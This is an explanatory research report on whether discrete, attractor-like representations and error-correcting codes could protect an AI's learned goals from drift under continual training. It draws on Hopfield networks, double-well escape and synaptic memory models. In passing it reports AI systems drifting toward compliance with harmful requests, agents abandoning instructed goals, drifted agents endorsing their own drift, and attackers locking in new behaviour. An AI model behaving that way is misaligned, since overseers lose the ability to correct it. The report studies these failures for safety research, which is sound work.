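# Can discrete, attractor-like representations protect learned goals from drift under continual training?

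## What it would mean for a learned goal to correct itself

Goal stability is the question of whether an AI system retains the goals its developers trained into it as it continues to learn. The question hardly arises for most current systems, because developers stop changing them before release, but it arises immediately for a system that learns while in use. One hopeful answer borrows from digital electronics, where a memory chip holds each bit as one of two separate states and corrects small errors by returning to the nearer one. If a neural network held its goals in a similar way, further learning might disturb them slightly without changing them for good. Whether that can happen depends mostly on what would restore the goals after a disturbance.

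### Weights, activations and goals

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text enters as numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with a grid of stored numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. These results, called activations, are the network's internal state and last only while it processes a given input. A language model converts its final activations into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment.

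A training program sets a neural network's weights, starting from random values. It shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process. Language models first learn to predict text this way. Developers then adjust the same weights again so that the model behaves acceptably, often using people's ratings of its answers. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that all this happens in large blocks before release. Praising a chatbot in a chat doesn't change its weights, and when it recalls something about a user, it has looked that up in a separate database.

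No one writes a goal into the network at any stage. A thermostat keeps its target temperature in one place, where an engineer can read or reset it. A language model refuses to help a poisoner because a very large number of weights together make refusal the likely output, and many of those weights also take part in writing code or translating French. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) concludes that "safety weights" are not separate from "capability weights", so a model that can forget an old skill can also forget its safety training.

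A learned goal is a disposition, acquired through training, to pursue or avoid certain outcomes. We define it by the model's behavior because that is easier than defining it by location, as a goal has no single known location in the model. A broad and lasting disposition, such as honesty, is usually called a value.

### How a goal drifts

Continual training means changing a model's weights further after its goals were first trained in. It includes later fine-tuning by a developer (extra training on narrower data) and updates that a system makes while people are using it. Updates during use are still rare. A June 2026 post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, describes continual learning as largely absent from language models, although the coding company Cursor has retrained its model on live use as often as every five hours.

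Drift is an unintended change in a learned goal, caused by later learning, self-modification or long use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary programming assistant whose weights update according to what satisfies its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals who need the code for a test, and most of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of such exchanges, the assistant becomes more likely to comply, even though no one has attacked it. The refusals that its evaluators recorded before release no longer reflect how it behaves.

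Subramani, Arike and colleagues generalise the worry in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in their 2026 series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. The post treats deployment as another phase of training, whose objective is to do well at whatever job the system has. Developers can choose their own training data carefully, but nobody selects the data from deployment with the model's values in mind. The post compares such a system to people whose pay depends on billable hours and who become less honest about their time.

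In that example the preference itself changes. The meaning of a goal can also change, and *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 book chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues, distinguishes the two. It calls the change motivation drift when someone learns to like mushrooms. It calls it representation drift when someone decides that cows are really pets and starts to protect them, because the attachment to pets is unchanged but now covers different animals. The chapter's harder case is a machine built to produce as much diamond as possible, where the designers define diamond as carbon atoms, each joined to four others. When the machine learns about quarks and deeper layers of physics, it has to work out what the old definition refers to in its new picture of the world.

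This distinction limits what digital storage could do for a goal. A system might keep the word "people" intact through every update and still revise its view of who counts as a person. In Herd's later essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), an agent concludes that some animals or AI systems are people and stores that conclusion, which substantially changes how it applies its commitment to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. Hard-wiring a goal prevents motivation drift, but Herd and colleagues think it makes representation drift worse. They suggest that humans cope with upheavals in their beliefs because people come to value the things they do for a goal for their own sake. For example, a Christian who loses the faith often goes on helping the poor. A machine with one fixed goal and no way to develop such attachments has no other values to guide it when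 the definition of that goal fails.

In 2023, Seth Herd, the chapter's first author, called this difficulty the alignment stability problem. A sufficiently intelligent agent with a single coherent goal would try to protect that goal from change. A deep network is more likely to balance many goals, each spread across its internal representations. Further learning can then shift what those goals mean, even if the agent never chooses to change them.

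In a 2024 note, Herd instead proposed keeping humans in the loop. If a system's central goal is to follow instructions, its supervisors can watch for changes in its values and correct them. Herd acknowledges that this design leaves several groups of people, possibly rivals, in command of very powerful systems, and that it doesn't help once a system has escaped their control. Following instructions is also a learned goal, so it has to survive the same continual training at least long enough for the supervisors to notice that the system's other values have changed. The 2018 chapter had already warned that "do what I mean" is hardly easier to interpret than any other goal once a system's concepts start to change.

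### Switches, dimmers and attractors

If the system is to hold its goals without supervisors, some part of it or of its training has to make the corrections they would have made. A dimmer has no such correction. Its knob can rest at any brightness, so if a passing sleeve moves it slightly, it stays there, and repeated bumps add up. A light switch has two resting positions and a spring, which returns the lever after a small nudge but sends it to the other position if it is pushed past the middle.

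The dimmer represents brightness continuously, and the switch represents it discretely. A discrete representation can take only separate values, which makes it possible to round small errors away, but the switch needs its spring to do the rounding. If you painted ten marks around the dimmer, people might start to speak of "setting three", but the knob would still stay wherever a brushing sleeve left it. Similarly, a network's internal states could fall into neat clusters without anything pulling them back after a small disturbance. Finding such clusters would therefore be encouraging for the idea that discrete representations protect learned goals, but it wouldn't settle the question.

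A resting position of the switch is an attractor, a state to which a system returns on its own after a small disturbance. Its basin is the set of states that lead back to it, and the restoring force is whatever moves the system back, here the spring. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Hopfield network in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper on how to test systems that keep learning. The network's units feed back into one another, and its designer chooses the weights so that each of several stored patterns is an attractor with its own basin. If the network starts near a pattern, it settles into that pattern. A run that begins in one basin reveals nothing about the others, so they warn against trusting a test in which every trial ended well. A deep basin would also make a bad goal just as hard to shift as a good one.

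For a model's weights, "basin" is often used more loosely to mean the region in which some behaviour stays the same, whether or not anything pulls the weights back when they move. Suppose the bulb on the dimmer looks equally bright over the last third of the knob's travel. The knob can drift a long way across that stretch before the light visibly fades. So when a behaviour survives a disturbance, there may be a restoring force, or the weights may only have moved within a region where the behaviour doesn't change.

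### Three processes that could restore a goal

In a learning system at least three processes could do the work of the spring.

**Activations settle while the weights stay fixed.** The Hopfield network works like this, and a language model in a long conversation might do something similar, because each answer becomes part of the input to the next. An odd turn in the conversation could fade or grow. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) shows a case where it grows. The paper uses "goal drift" differently from this report, to mean an agent's departure from a goal given in its instructions, within one session and without any weight changes. The experimenters told agents to maximise profit in a stock-trading simulation and kept up pressure against that goal for 30 steps. They then took the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had strayed from the goal, and had other models continue it for ten more steps.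 Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started fresh, continued to depart from the goal and generally strayed further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held to the goal consistently.

The same series of posts that raised the billable-hours comparison proposes a gentler experiment. Researchers would give a model a list of principles, ask it for amendments, pass the amended list to a fresh copy, and repeat until the copies request no more changes. A list that the copies leave unchanged is a fixed point. To show that it is also an attractor, researchers would have to start from slightly altered versions of the list and check whether the process leads back to it.

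**Weights return during later training.** Weights change only when they are updated, so any force that restores them has to come from training. A local minimum of the loss, a setting from which every small change makes the loss worse, can act as an attractor for the weights, and Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that there are many such minima. But when the training data change, the loss changes too, and the weights at which a model learned to be honest may not be a minimum of a loss that rewards closing sales. Something in the new training therefore has to push the weights back toward the old goal. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises one possibility, a small amount of character training (training meant to instil a settled personality and values) each day before the model returns to its work.

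**An agent notices a change in itself and repairs it.** *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model edits its own weights, including to repair a damaged copy of itself. Known answers can show whether a repair to an ability has worked, but there are no such answers for a goal. The agent would need a reference copy, a stored version of the goal or of the model that does not change, and would have to keep treating it as the standard. An agent whose goal has already drifted may instead judge the drift to be an improvement.

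Each of these processes needs its own evidence, because a system can have one without another. A Hopfield network can recover a pattern from a badly garbled input and still lose it permanently when someone overwrites the weights. A model whose values come back in a later round of training may still lose them halfway through a long conversation. A model could also repair a damaged copy of itself without having any attractors.

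### Two tests

The basic test for a restoring force is whether a goal that has moved returns once the disturbance stops. A model that behaves the same before, during and after some extra training has not passed this test, because its goal may never have moved. The training may have been too weak, or the weights may have drifted through a region where changes don't show in behaviour. A system can also fail the test outright. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that an attacker could drive a learning system into a new pattern of behaviour that persists long after the triggering inputs have ended. In that case, the system may well have an attractor but have settled into the wrong one.

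Does the goal hold during a continuing directed push, meaning a disturbance that keeps the same direction from step to step? Random noise tends to cancel out, but training gradients may not. The programming assistant whose users kept objecting to its refusals faced a directed push, since nearly every lesson favoured compliance.

A steady push can move a goal much further than random noise of the same size. Let x be the goal's distance from its original setting. At each step, a disturbance adds p and a restoring force removes a fraction k of the existing distance, so the new distance is (1 − k)x + p. For a steady push, p is always 1; for noise, p is 1 or −1 with equal chance. With no restoring force, the push moves the goal 1,000 units in 1,000 steps, while noise typically moves it about 32 units (the square root of 1,000). If k is one tenth, noise usually leaves the goal within two or three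 units of its original setting. The steady push moves it out to p/k, or 10 units, where it stays until the push stops and the restoring force brings it back.

That holds only if the basin is wide enough. If its edge is at 8 units, the steady push carries the goal over it on the sixteenth step, even though the restoring force acts throughout. Random steps of the same size would seldom get that far. The same goal, with the same restoring force, can therefore look safe in an experiment with noise and be lost within a few steps of real training. Whether it survives depends on the strength of the push relative to the restoring force, and on the distance to the edge.

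Developers could also cap how far a system may move from the version they evaluated. Both the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the 2026 series of posts discuss such limits. Under steady pressure, the goal would move to the limit and stay there even after the pressure stopped, because a cap does nothing to move it back.

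## What attractor networks correct, and what happens when their connections change

Attractor networks, unlike a cap, have a restoring force. Neuroscientists and physicists have studied them for about fifty years, mostly as models of memory, and know fairly precisely which errors the networks correct. But most of this work is about a network's activity while its connections stay fixed, and continual training changes the connections.

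### Recalling a pattern from a damaged cue

The physicist John Hopfield described the best-known attractor network model in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). The model is a memory that returns a whole item when given only part of it. For example, an ideal memory of this type would find the full reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier when given the misspelt fragment "Vannier, (1941)".

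A Hopfield network consists of N units, each in state +1 or −1. Every unit is connected to every other unit, with a weight that is the same in both directions. A positive weight favours equal states, and a negative weight favours opposite states. The units update one at a time, in random order. To update, a unit multiplies each other unit's state by the weight of their connection and adds up the results. It takes the state +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if the sum is negative, and keeps its current state if the sum is zero.

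The network stores memories in the weights between its units. To store a pattern, the designer adds 1 to the weight between every two units that have the same state in the pattern, and subtracts 1 if their states are opposite. This is a version of the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, under which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. To store more patterns, the designer repeats the procedure on the same weights, adding to their existing values.

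For example, a network of five units can store the single pattern + + + − −. The rule sets the weight between two units to +1 if their signs match in the pattern and −1 if they differ. Suppose the network starts with its first unit wrong, at − + + − −. When unit 1 updates, units 2 and 3 each contribute (+1)(+1), and units 4 and 5 each contribute (−1)(−1). The sum is 4, so unit 1 switches to +1. If another unit updates first, its sum is smaller in magnitude but has the same sign as its current state, so the unit doesn't change. Once the network has recovered the pattern, further updates don't change it.

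To show that such a network must come to rest, Hopfield defined an energy for each of its states. In the ±1 version, the energy is minus the sum, over all pairs of units, of the weight multiplied by the two units' states. In the example, each of the ten pairs contributes −1 if the product of its states has the same sign as its weight, and +1 if not. All ten pairs match in the stored pattern, so its energy is −10. Four pairs don't match in the damaged cue, so its energy is −2. A unit switches only when doing so lowers the energy, so the energy falls until no single switch can lower it further. The stored pattern is one such minimum, and the network settles into it from the damaged cue.

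The mirror image of the pattern, − − − + +, has the same energy, because reversing every unit doesn't change which pairs of units match. A cue with three of its five units wrong is closer to the mirror image, so it settles there. The network therefore corrects small errors, but when most of the units are wrong, it reverses the remaining correct ones too.

Hopfield also simulated networks of 30 units holding five random patterns. When a network started from a stored pattern with up to five units altered, it reached the nearest memory more than 90 percent of the time. With 12 units altered, it did so about 20 percent of the time. When it started from a random state, about 85 percent of runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and about 10 percent ended in stable states that corresponded to nothing he had stored. Finding that a state is stable therefore does not show that anyone intended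 to store it.

The two-state units are convenient but not essential. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the results to units whose output varies smoothly. The separate resting states come from how the units interact, so a network of continuous units can still hold discrete memories.

### What happens when the network is full

Every pattern contributes to every weight, so the patterns interfere. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern contributes about N to the sum at each unit, always in favour of the correct state. Each of the other patterns contributes about √N, which is as likely to favour the wrong state as the correct one. Together, n patterns produce interference of about √(nN), which becomes comparable with N once n reaches some fixed fraction of N.

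Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated that fraction for very large networks and random patterns. It is about 0.138, so 10,000 units can hold about 1,380 patterns. Just below the limit, the network comes to rest with about 1.5 percent of its units wrong. Just above it, by their calculation, there is no resting state near any stored pattern. Small networks fail more gradually. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half led to resting states with fewer than five errors, and the others led to quite different states. With 500, none of the stored patterns was stable.

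Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* that the basins shrink as patterns accumulate, so each memory tolerates less damage even before the network reaches its limit. A test that started the network exactly at a stored pattern could miss this, since the pattern may remain stable long after most of its basin has gone. If a network held a goal in this way, a long series of unrelated lessons could remove the goal even if none of them contradicted it, and the goal would look almost intact until shortly before it disappeared.

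### Attractors without separate states

Some quantities, such as the direction an animal is facing, vary continuously. Networks can hold them with a continuous attractor, an unbroken line or surface of resting states. The standard example is a ring of neurons in which neighbours excite one another and distant neurons inhibit one another. Activity gathers into a single bump, whose position on the ring represents the direction. The connections restore the bump's shape if noise distorts it, but they don't return it to its earlier position if noise moves it along the ring.

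In their review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2022) explain that a discrete attractor continually erases small disturbances to a stored memory, whereas disturbances along a continuous attractor accumulate. The variance of the resulting error grows in proportion to KT/N, where K is the number of dimensions along which the state can move, T is the elapsed time and N is the number of neurons. Quadrupling the time therefore doubles the typical error. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves it, but the error still grows with time.

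When an animal turns its head, neurons that signal the speed of the turn push the bump around the ring, which keeps it matched to the animal's heading. The bump's position is the running total of these pushes. A goal stored as a position on a continuous attractor would likewise move under steady pressure, however small.

Continuous attractors are also fragile, which has led to the idea that discrete states might form on their own. In the hippocampus, a brain region that represents an animal's location, the same neurons take part in separate maps of different places. Agmon and Burak (2023), in *Simultaneous embedding of multiple attractor manifolds in a recurrent neural network*, simulated 600 neurons that held several ring-shaped maps in the same connections, with the neurons in a different random order on each ring. With one map, the bump stayed wherever they placed it. Adding a second map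 made the valley's flat floor uneven. With ten maps, the bump slid within about three seconds to one of a limited number of low points and stayed there.

The low points are true discrete attractors, but their positions depend on accidental interference between the maps. A bump that starts between two of them moves steadily away from the value it was supposed to preserve. This rounding protects a goal only if the goal already matches one of the available states; otherwise it replaces the goal with a neighbouring one. Agmon and Burak therefore regard the unevenness as a fault. They calculated small weight adjustments that made the floor nearly flat again and sharply reduced the drift.

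Changing the weights at random has a similar effect. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the connections of a six-neuron ring, and its continuous ring of resting states broke up into between 2 and 12 separate ones, some stable and some unstable. They also proved that, under fairly general conditions, a slightly disturbed network keeps a ring along which activity moves only slowly, and that the average error after time t is at most t times the fastest speed on that ring. So an imperfect continuous attractor can be an adequate memory for seconds or minutes, but learned goals have to last much longer.

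### Noise and pressure in a double well

A discrete attractor does better than a continuous one against noise, but how much protection does it give against a push that never lets up? The simplest case that can answer this is a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Let the ball's position be x and the height of the ground be

U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2.

The valley floors are at x = 1 and x = −1, and a hilltop at x = 0 stands 1/4 above them. The slope pushes the ball with a force of x − x³, which is zero at the floors and pushes the ball back if it is displaced slightly from either one. Suppose that x = 1 represents the original goal and x = −1 a different one.

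Random kicks make the ball jiggle around x = 1. Let D be the strength of this noise, so that the kicks alone would spread the ball's position with a variance of 2D per unit of time. Most kicks achieve nothing, because the slope undoes them. Very occasionally, enough of them point the same way in quick succession to carry the ball over the hilltop. Berglund (2013), in *Kramers' Law*, reviews the formula for the average wait, which holds when the noise is weak compared with the barrier:

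average escape time ≈ 2π / √(curvature at the floor × curvature at the top) × exp(barrier height / D).

In this landscape the curvatures are 2 and 1 (ignoring the sign at the top) and the barrier is 1/4, so the average escape time is about 4.4 × exp(0.25/D). At D = 0.05, it is about 660 time units. Halving the noise to 0.025 raises it to about 98,000, and halving it again raises it to about two billion. Amit and colleagues found that in large attractor networks the barriers around stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of units, so how long a pattern survives a given level of noise should grow exponentially with network size.

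A constant push F toward the other valley changes the total force to x − x³ − F. The slope's own force peaks at 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at x ≈ 0.58. If F is smaller than this, the ball comes to rest where the two forces balance, slightly displaced from x = 1. If F is larger, the slope is nowhere strong enough to balance it, so the valley disappears and the ball slides to the other side even without noise. *A sample-paths approach to noise-induced synchronization* (Berglund and Gentz, 2000) gives the same threshold for this landscape.

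The table shows both effects together, with the noise fixed at D = 0.025. The first three times come from the escape formula, and the last is the time the ball takes to slide from x = 1 to x = 0 without noise.

| Constant push F | Where the ball rests | Average time until it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | about 98,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | about 2,700 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | about 150 |
| 0.4 | no resting place on this side | about 17 |

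A push of about half the critical size moves the ball by only 0.12, but it lowers the barrier so much that the same noise expels the ball more than 600 times sooner. Anyone who measured only the displacement would greatly overestimate how safe the goal was.

Making the landscape steeper helps far less against a steady push than against noise, because the critical push grows in proportion to barrier height, while the average escape time grows exponentially. If every height doubles, the critical push doubles from 0.385 to 0.77, but the average escape time at D = 0.025 rises from about 98,000 to about a billion.

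The earlier arithmetic overstated the restoring force near the edge of the basin. It assumed that the force removed a fixed fraction of the error at each step, so the force kept growing until the goal reached the edge. In the double well, the force peaks just over two fifths of the way from the floor to the hilltop and then weakens. A ball pushed past that point meets less and less resistance, and once it crosses the hilltop, the barrier protects the new goal instead of the original one.

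Having many valleys in a row, as a goal with many possible settings might, does not help either. *Intermediate scattering function of Brownian particles in a tilted cosine potential* (2026) analyses a particle on a long series of identical bumps with a constant tilt. At the critical tilt, each valley merges with the neighbouring peak. Beyond it, the particle has nowhere to rest and keeps sliding for as long as the tilt lasts.

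### Learning reshapes the landscape

So far, disturbances have changed the network's state but left the valleys in place. Learning moves the valleys themselves, and the five-unit network shows how easily this can happen. It holds the pattern + + + − −. Suppose it now learns − + + − −, a revised version that differs only in the first unit. The new pattern's contributions to unit 1's four weights are the opposite of the old ones, so all four weights become zero. The network still corrects errors in the other units, but unit 1 now stays in whatever state it is in.

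If the network learns the revised version a second time, the four weights reverse their original signs. If the network then starts in a perfect copy of the old pattern, the sum at unit 1 is −4, so the unit switches to −1 and the network settles into the revised version. The old pattern now acts as a damaged cue for the new one, so error correction, which is as strong as before, removes the original goal instead of restoring it.

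This happens because the updates act on the units' states and never on the weights, so training in a new pattern meets no resistance.

In Hopfield's larger simulations, stored patterns interfered with each other more when they were more alike. He stored seven random patterns in a network of 100 units and added an eighth that differed from one of them in 30, 20 or 10 places. With 30 differences, both similar patterns were usually stable. With 20, they usually remained separate, but their resting states moved. With 10, the two often merged into one. A small revision of an existing goal is therefore more likely to disrupt it than learning something unrelated, at least until the network reaches its capacity.

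Hopfield also tried restricting each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3. Further increases had no effect on a weight already at its maximum, but later learning could still reduce it. Old memories therefore faded as new ones were stored, which prevented the general collapse that follows overloading, but the network retained only recent patterns. That may suit a memory of daily events, but a goal that developers trained in at the beginning would be among the first things lost.

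Coarse weights can make forgetting very fast. Suppose a network has a million synapses (connections between neurons), each either weak or strong, and every new memory sets a random half of them to the values that store it. The share of synapses still carrying an old memory then halves with each new one, from a half to a quarter to an eighth. Chance agreement among a million synapses fluctuates by about one part in a thousand, so the old memory becomes indistinguishable from chance after about nine new memories. With a hundred times as many synapses, it would last for only about three more. If each memory changed just 1 percent of the million synapses, the old one would last for about 230 new memories, but its trace would start out fifty times weaker.

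Amit and Fusi (1994), in *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses*, established the general result that when synapses have a limited number of levels, the number of memories that survive grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses, unless each memory changes very few of them. This counts against a simple version of the digital analogy. Disturbances too small to switch a two-level synapse leave it unchanged, but once learning switches it, it retains no trace of its earlier value.

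Memories can last longer even when each synapse has only two levels. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, gave each synapse a series of hidden states that differ in how readily it switches between levels. Events that favour its present strength move it into states from which it is harder to switch. Other synapses remain easy to change and store new memories. Old memories then fade roughly as a power of time, which is much slower in the long run than the repeated halving in the example. The scheme suits a stream of unrelated memories, some of which strengthen a given synapse while others weaken it. If a long run of lessons all pushed against a synapse's present strength, even a well-protected synapse would eventually switch, and further lessons would then make the new value hard to reverse.

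Whether new learning overwrites old memories also depends on the learning rule. *Symmetry of learning rate in synaptic plasticity* compares two simulated rules for changing synapses. With one, the network kept its stored memories despite noise and new memories, and could still learn, while with the other, new inputs continually replaced what was stored. Some models can therefore avoid overwriting, but preserving a memory while the network learns other things doesn't show that the memory would survive training aimed at changing it.

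### Repair while the connections keep changing

Brains face this problem constantly. Experiments have found that up to half of the synapses in parts of the cortex can turn over within weeks, yet people and animals keep many memories for years. The activity that represents a familiar thing can also change, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) recorded how individual neurons in mice responded to odours over several weeks. On any given day, the activity was enough to tell the odours apart. But a simple classifier trained on the first day's recordings was almost at chance 32 days later. Teaching the mice to fear an odour did not stabilise the responses. Daily exposure to the same odour slowed the drift, which sped up again when the exposure stopped.

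A brain may cope with such signals because the neurons reading them keep adjusting. Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, modelled neurons that read a slowly changing population of other neurons. Hebbian learning strengthened the inputs that still matched a reading neuron's response, while a second process kept its overall activity within its usual range. Because many inputs carried overlapping information, the reading neuron could use the inputs that had not yet changed to relearn the ones that had, without an external error signal. This works only if the inputs change gradually and not all together. If most of them shifted in the same direction, they would consistently indicate the wrong response, and the reading neuron could not detect the error.

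The network could also repair the stored pattern itself by reactivating it. Fauth and van Rossum (2019), in *Self-organized reactivation maintains and reinforces memories despite synaptic turnover*, simulated 240 neurons with up to 16 synapses between each pair. They stimulated three separate groups of 30 neurons in turn during a learning phase of about nine hours. Synapses between neurons that were active together grew stronger, and stronger synapses were less likely to vanish. The network then alternated between sensory phases with random stimulation, which lasted four hours on average, and rest phases with no stimulation, which averaged two hours.

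During rest, noise was enough to set off one of the trained groups. Its neurons excited one another until the whole group was active, which strengthened the synapses among them again. Without rest phases, the connections inside the groups weakened, and the synapses disappeared over the following days. With rest phases, the groups survived and became more strongly connected, even though the network replaced about 10 percent of their synapses each day. Recall also improved: immediately after learning, errors increased once more than 15 percent of a cue was corrupt, but after repeated rest the network tolerated considerably more corruption. As little as three minutes of rest could maintain a strongly connected group through 20 hours of sensory input.

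Here the connections do have an attractor. The number of synapses in a group moved toward the same stable value whether it started too high or too low, provided there were enough for the group to reactivate. Below that minimum, the group stayed silent during rest and decayed. The groups always weaken between rest phases, so the restoring force also works against a steady push in one direction. It can still fail. When Fauth and van Rossum stopped the network from creating and removing synapses after learning, the memories lasted several days, until one long sensory phase at about 100 hours left all three groups too weak to reactivate.

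The model leaves out the disturbance that matters most for a learned goal, which is new training that contradicts it. During the sensory phases, Fauth and van Rossum stimulated only neurons outside the trained groups, so that the random input would not accidentally reactivate a memory. The memories therefore only had to survive a lack of stimulation during these phases.

A further simulation suggests that reactivation can also change what it maintains. Two groups of 30 neurons shared five members. Both groups survived for five days with their overlap intact when the model used its usual mechanism for ending each burst of activity. When it used a different but biologically plausible mechanism, the shared neurons gradually joined one group or the other, and the overlap disappeared. Reactivation strengthens whatever the network currently holds, so an error that has already entered a group's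 connections can become part of the memory. *Emergence and maintenance of modularity in neural networks* reports a related effect in a 2025 model, where spontaneous recalls completed two groups that the network had learned only imperfectly. This is useful if the incomplete pattern leads to the right one, but the network has no reference copy to check against.

Some evidence suggests that real brains depend on reactivation to maintain memories. *Comparing Theories for the Maintenance of Late LTP and Long-Term Memory*, a computational study from 2020, cites experiments in which animals learned a fear or a taste and, several months later, researchers reduced a receptor involved in strengthening synapses. This impaired the old memories, as expected if brains have to keep strengthening them. The daily character training that researchers have suggested for language models would serve a similar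 purpose, with the advantage that its examples could come from a fixed set outside the model.

A memory can also last without repair if the processes that wear down the connections don't affect it. In *Stable memory with unstable synapses*, Susman, Brenner and Barak (2019) simulated networks of 128 neurons whose connections fluctuated at random while a regulating process kept their activity stable. They compared two ways of storing a memory. A Hopfield-style memory changes the connections between two neurons equally in both directions and produces a fixed pattern of activity. The alternative changes them by opposite amounts and produces activity that cycles. When every connection decayed toward zero, both types of memory vanished at the same rate. When the regulating process instead held firing rates near a target, or reduced correlations between neurons, the fixed patterns decayed quickly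 and the cycling ones persisted.

This happens because the regulating process must suppress self-reinforcing patterns to keep activity stable, and a Hopfield-style memory is such a pattern. Stability doesn't require suppressing the cycling memories, so the process barely affects them. They are protected only as long as its effect on them stays this small. New learning in the same model changes the type of connection that stores the cycling memories. The network later learned a second memory and kept both, but the second stimulus drove its activity along different directions from the first. If later learning had altered the first memory, nothing in the model would have restored it.

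## What error-correcting codes can and cannot preserve

Attractor networks correct errors through interactions between their units, whereas engineers design codes to correct errors in digital data. Coding theory defines exactly which kinds of damage stored data can survive, and similar conditions have to hold for learned goals to last as digital data do.

### Copies, votes and repairs

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message by storing it with more symbols than it needs. Only some sequences of symbols, called codewords, are valid. A decoder replaces a damaged sequence with the codeword most likely to have produced it. The simplest example is a repetition code. With five copies of each bit, the codewords are 00000 and 11111. The other 30 five-bit sequences can only result from errors, and the decoder decodes them by majority vote.

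Suppose each of the five copies has a 1 percent chance of flipping in every interval, independently of the others. A majority vote after one interval is wrong only if at least three copies have flipped, which happens about once in 100,000 intervals. If the decoder rewrites all five copies with the winning value after each vote, it corrects any one or two flipped copies before the next interval, and the chance of losing the bit over 100 intervals is about 0.1 percent.

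Now suppose nobody rewrites the copies until the end. After 100 intervals, each copy is wrong with probability (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 43 percent, and a vote among the five is wrong about 38 percent of the time. Without repair, the same redundancy achieves almost nothing. Repairing every ten intervals gives a result in between, with about a 6 percent chance of loss.

More copies can make up for a lack of repair, but only for a while. After 1,000 intervals without repair, correct copies outnumber wrong ones by so little that a majority vote would need more than a quintillion copies to be 99 percent reliable. With repair after every interval, five copies achieve the same reliability. Gács (1986) gives the general rule that information stored anywhere during a computation decays and must be actively maintained.

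Errors that all go in one direction do no extra harm to a code that is repaired regularly. If the copies can flip only from 1 to 0, repair after every interval still keeps the chance of losing a 1 at about 0.1 percent. Without repair, each copy has a 63 percent chance of having flipped by the end, and the vote is wrong 74 percent of the time. Adding copies without repair would make the vote wrong more often.

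Extra copies don't protect a bit against a single cause that flips them all together. Suppose a power surge does this once in 1,000 intervals on average. Even with constant repair, the chance of holding the wrong bit after 100 intervals rises to about 9 percent, whether there are five copies or fifty. The copies all agree after a surge, so the decoder detects no error.

### How much redundancy a message needs

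Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, published in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, shows that making errors ever rarer doesn't require ever more copies of each bit. Every noisy channel has a capacity, measured in bits per symbol. Some code can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below the capacity, but no code can do so above it. If symbols flip 1 percent of the time, the capacity is about 0.92 bits per symbol, so a sufficiently long message needs only about 9 percent more symbols than it has bits. Sending each bit five times adds 400 percent and still gets about one bit in 100,000 wrong.

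Shannon proved that good codes exist without showing how to build them, but the paper includes a small one devised by Richard Hamming. Each block has seven binary symbols, X₁ to X₇. Four of them (X₃, X₅, X₆ and X₇) carry the message, and the sender chooses the other three to make these sums even:

- X₄ + X₅ + X₆ + X₇
- X₂ + X₃ + X₆ + X₇
- X₁ + X₃ + X₅ + X₇

The receiver writes 0 for each even sum and 1 for each odd one. The three digits, read as a binary number, give the position of the wrong symbol. For example, the message 1011 becomes the block 0110011. If the sixth symbol flips, the sums are odd, odd and even, which gives 110, or six in binary.

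If the seventh symbol flips as well, the digits are 001. The decoder then changes the first symbol, which was correct, and produces 1110000. This is a valid codeword for a different message, 1000, so the mistake can't be detected from the result. As in a Hopfield network that starts too far from the stored pattern, error correction makes the error worse. Hamming's code suits noise that corrupts at most one symbol per block, and Shannon stresses that redundancy has to fit the structure of the noise.

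### Reliable results from unreliable parts

Shannon's theorem assumes a perfect decoder, but brains and computers have to correct errors using parts that also fail. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann worked out what such parts can achieve.

The basic component in his analysis takes a majority vote of three inputs that ought to agree. Let η be the probability that any one input is wrong and ε the probability that the component itself misfires. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the error rate of the output is

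ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Suppose a signal passes through a long series of such votes. If each component fails 8 percent of the time, the error rate rises from 8 percent to 9.5 and then 10.1, and levels off just below 11. If each component fails 20 percent of the time, the error rate rises from 20 percent to 26, 30 and 33, and keeps climbing toward 50, where the output is unrelated to the input. The error threshold, the rate of component errors above which a given error-correcting scheme stops working, is one in six for this scheme.

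A component failure rate of one in six is the limit for the most favourable case. Most components in a working circuit combine signals that may differ, which adds errors, so von Neumann's first full design required a failure rate below 0.73 percent. Later designs work at rates up to one in six, and *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) determines the exact threshold for circuits whose components have any odd number of inputs.

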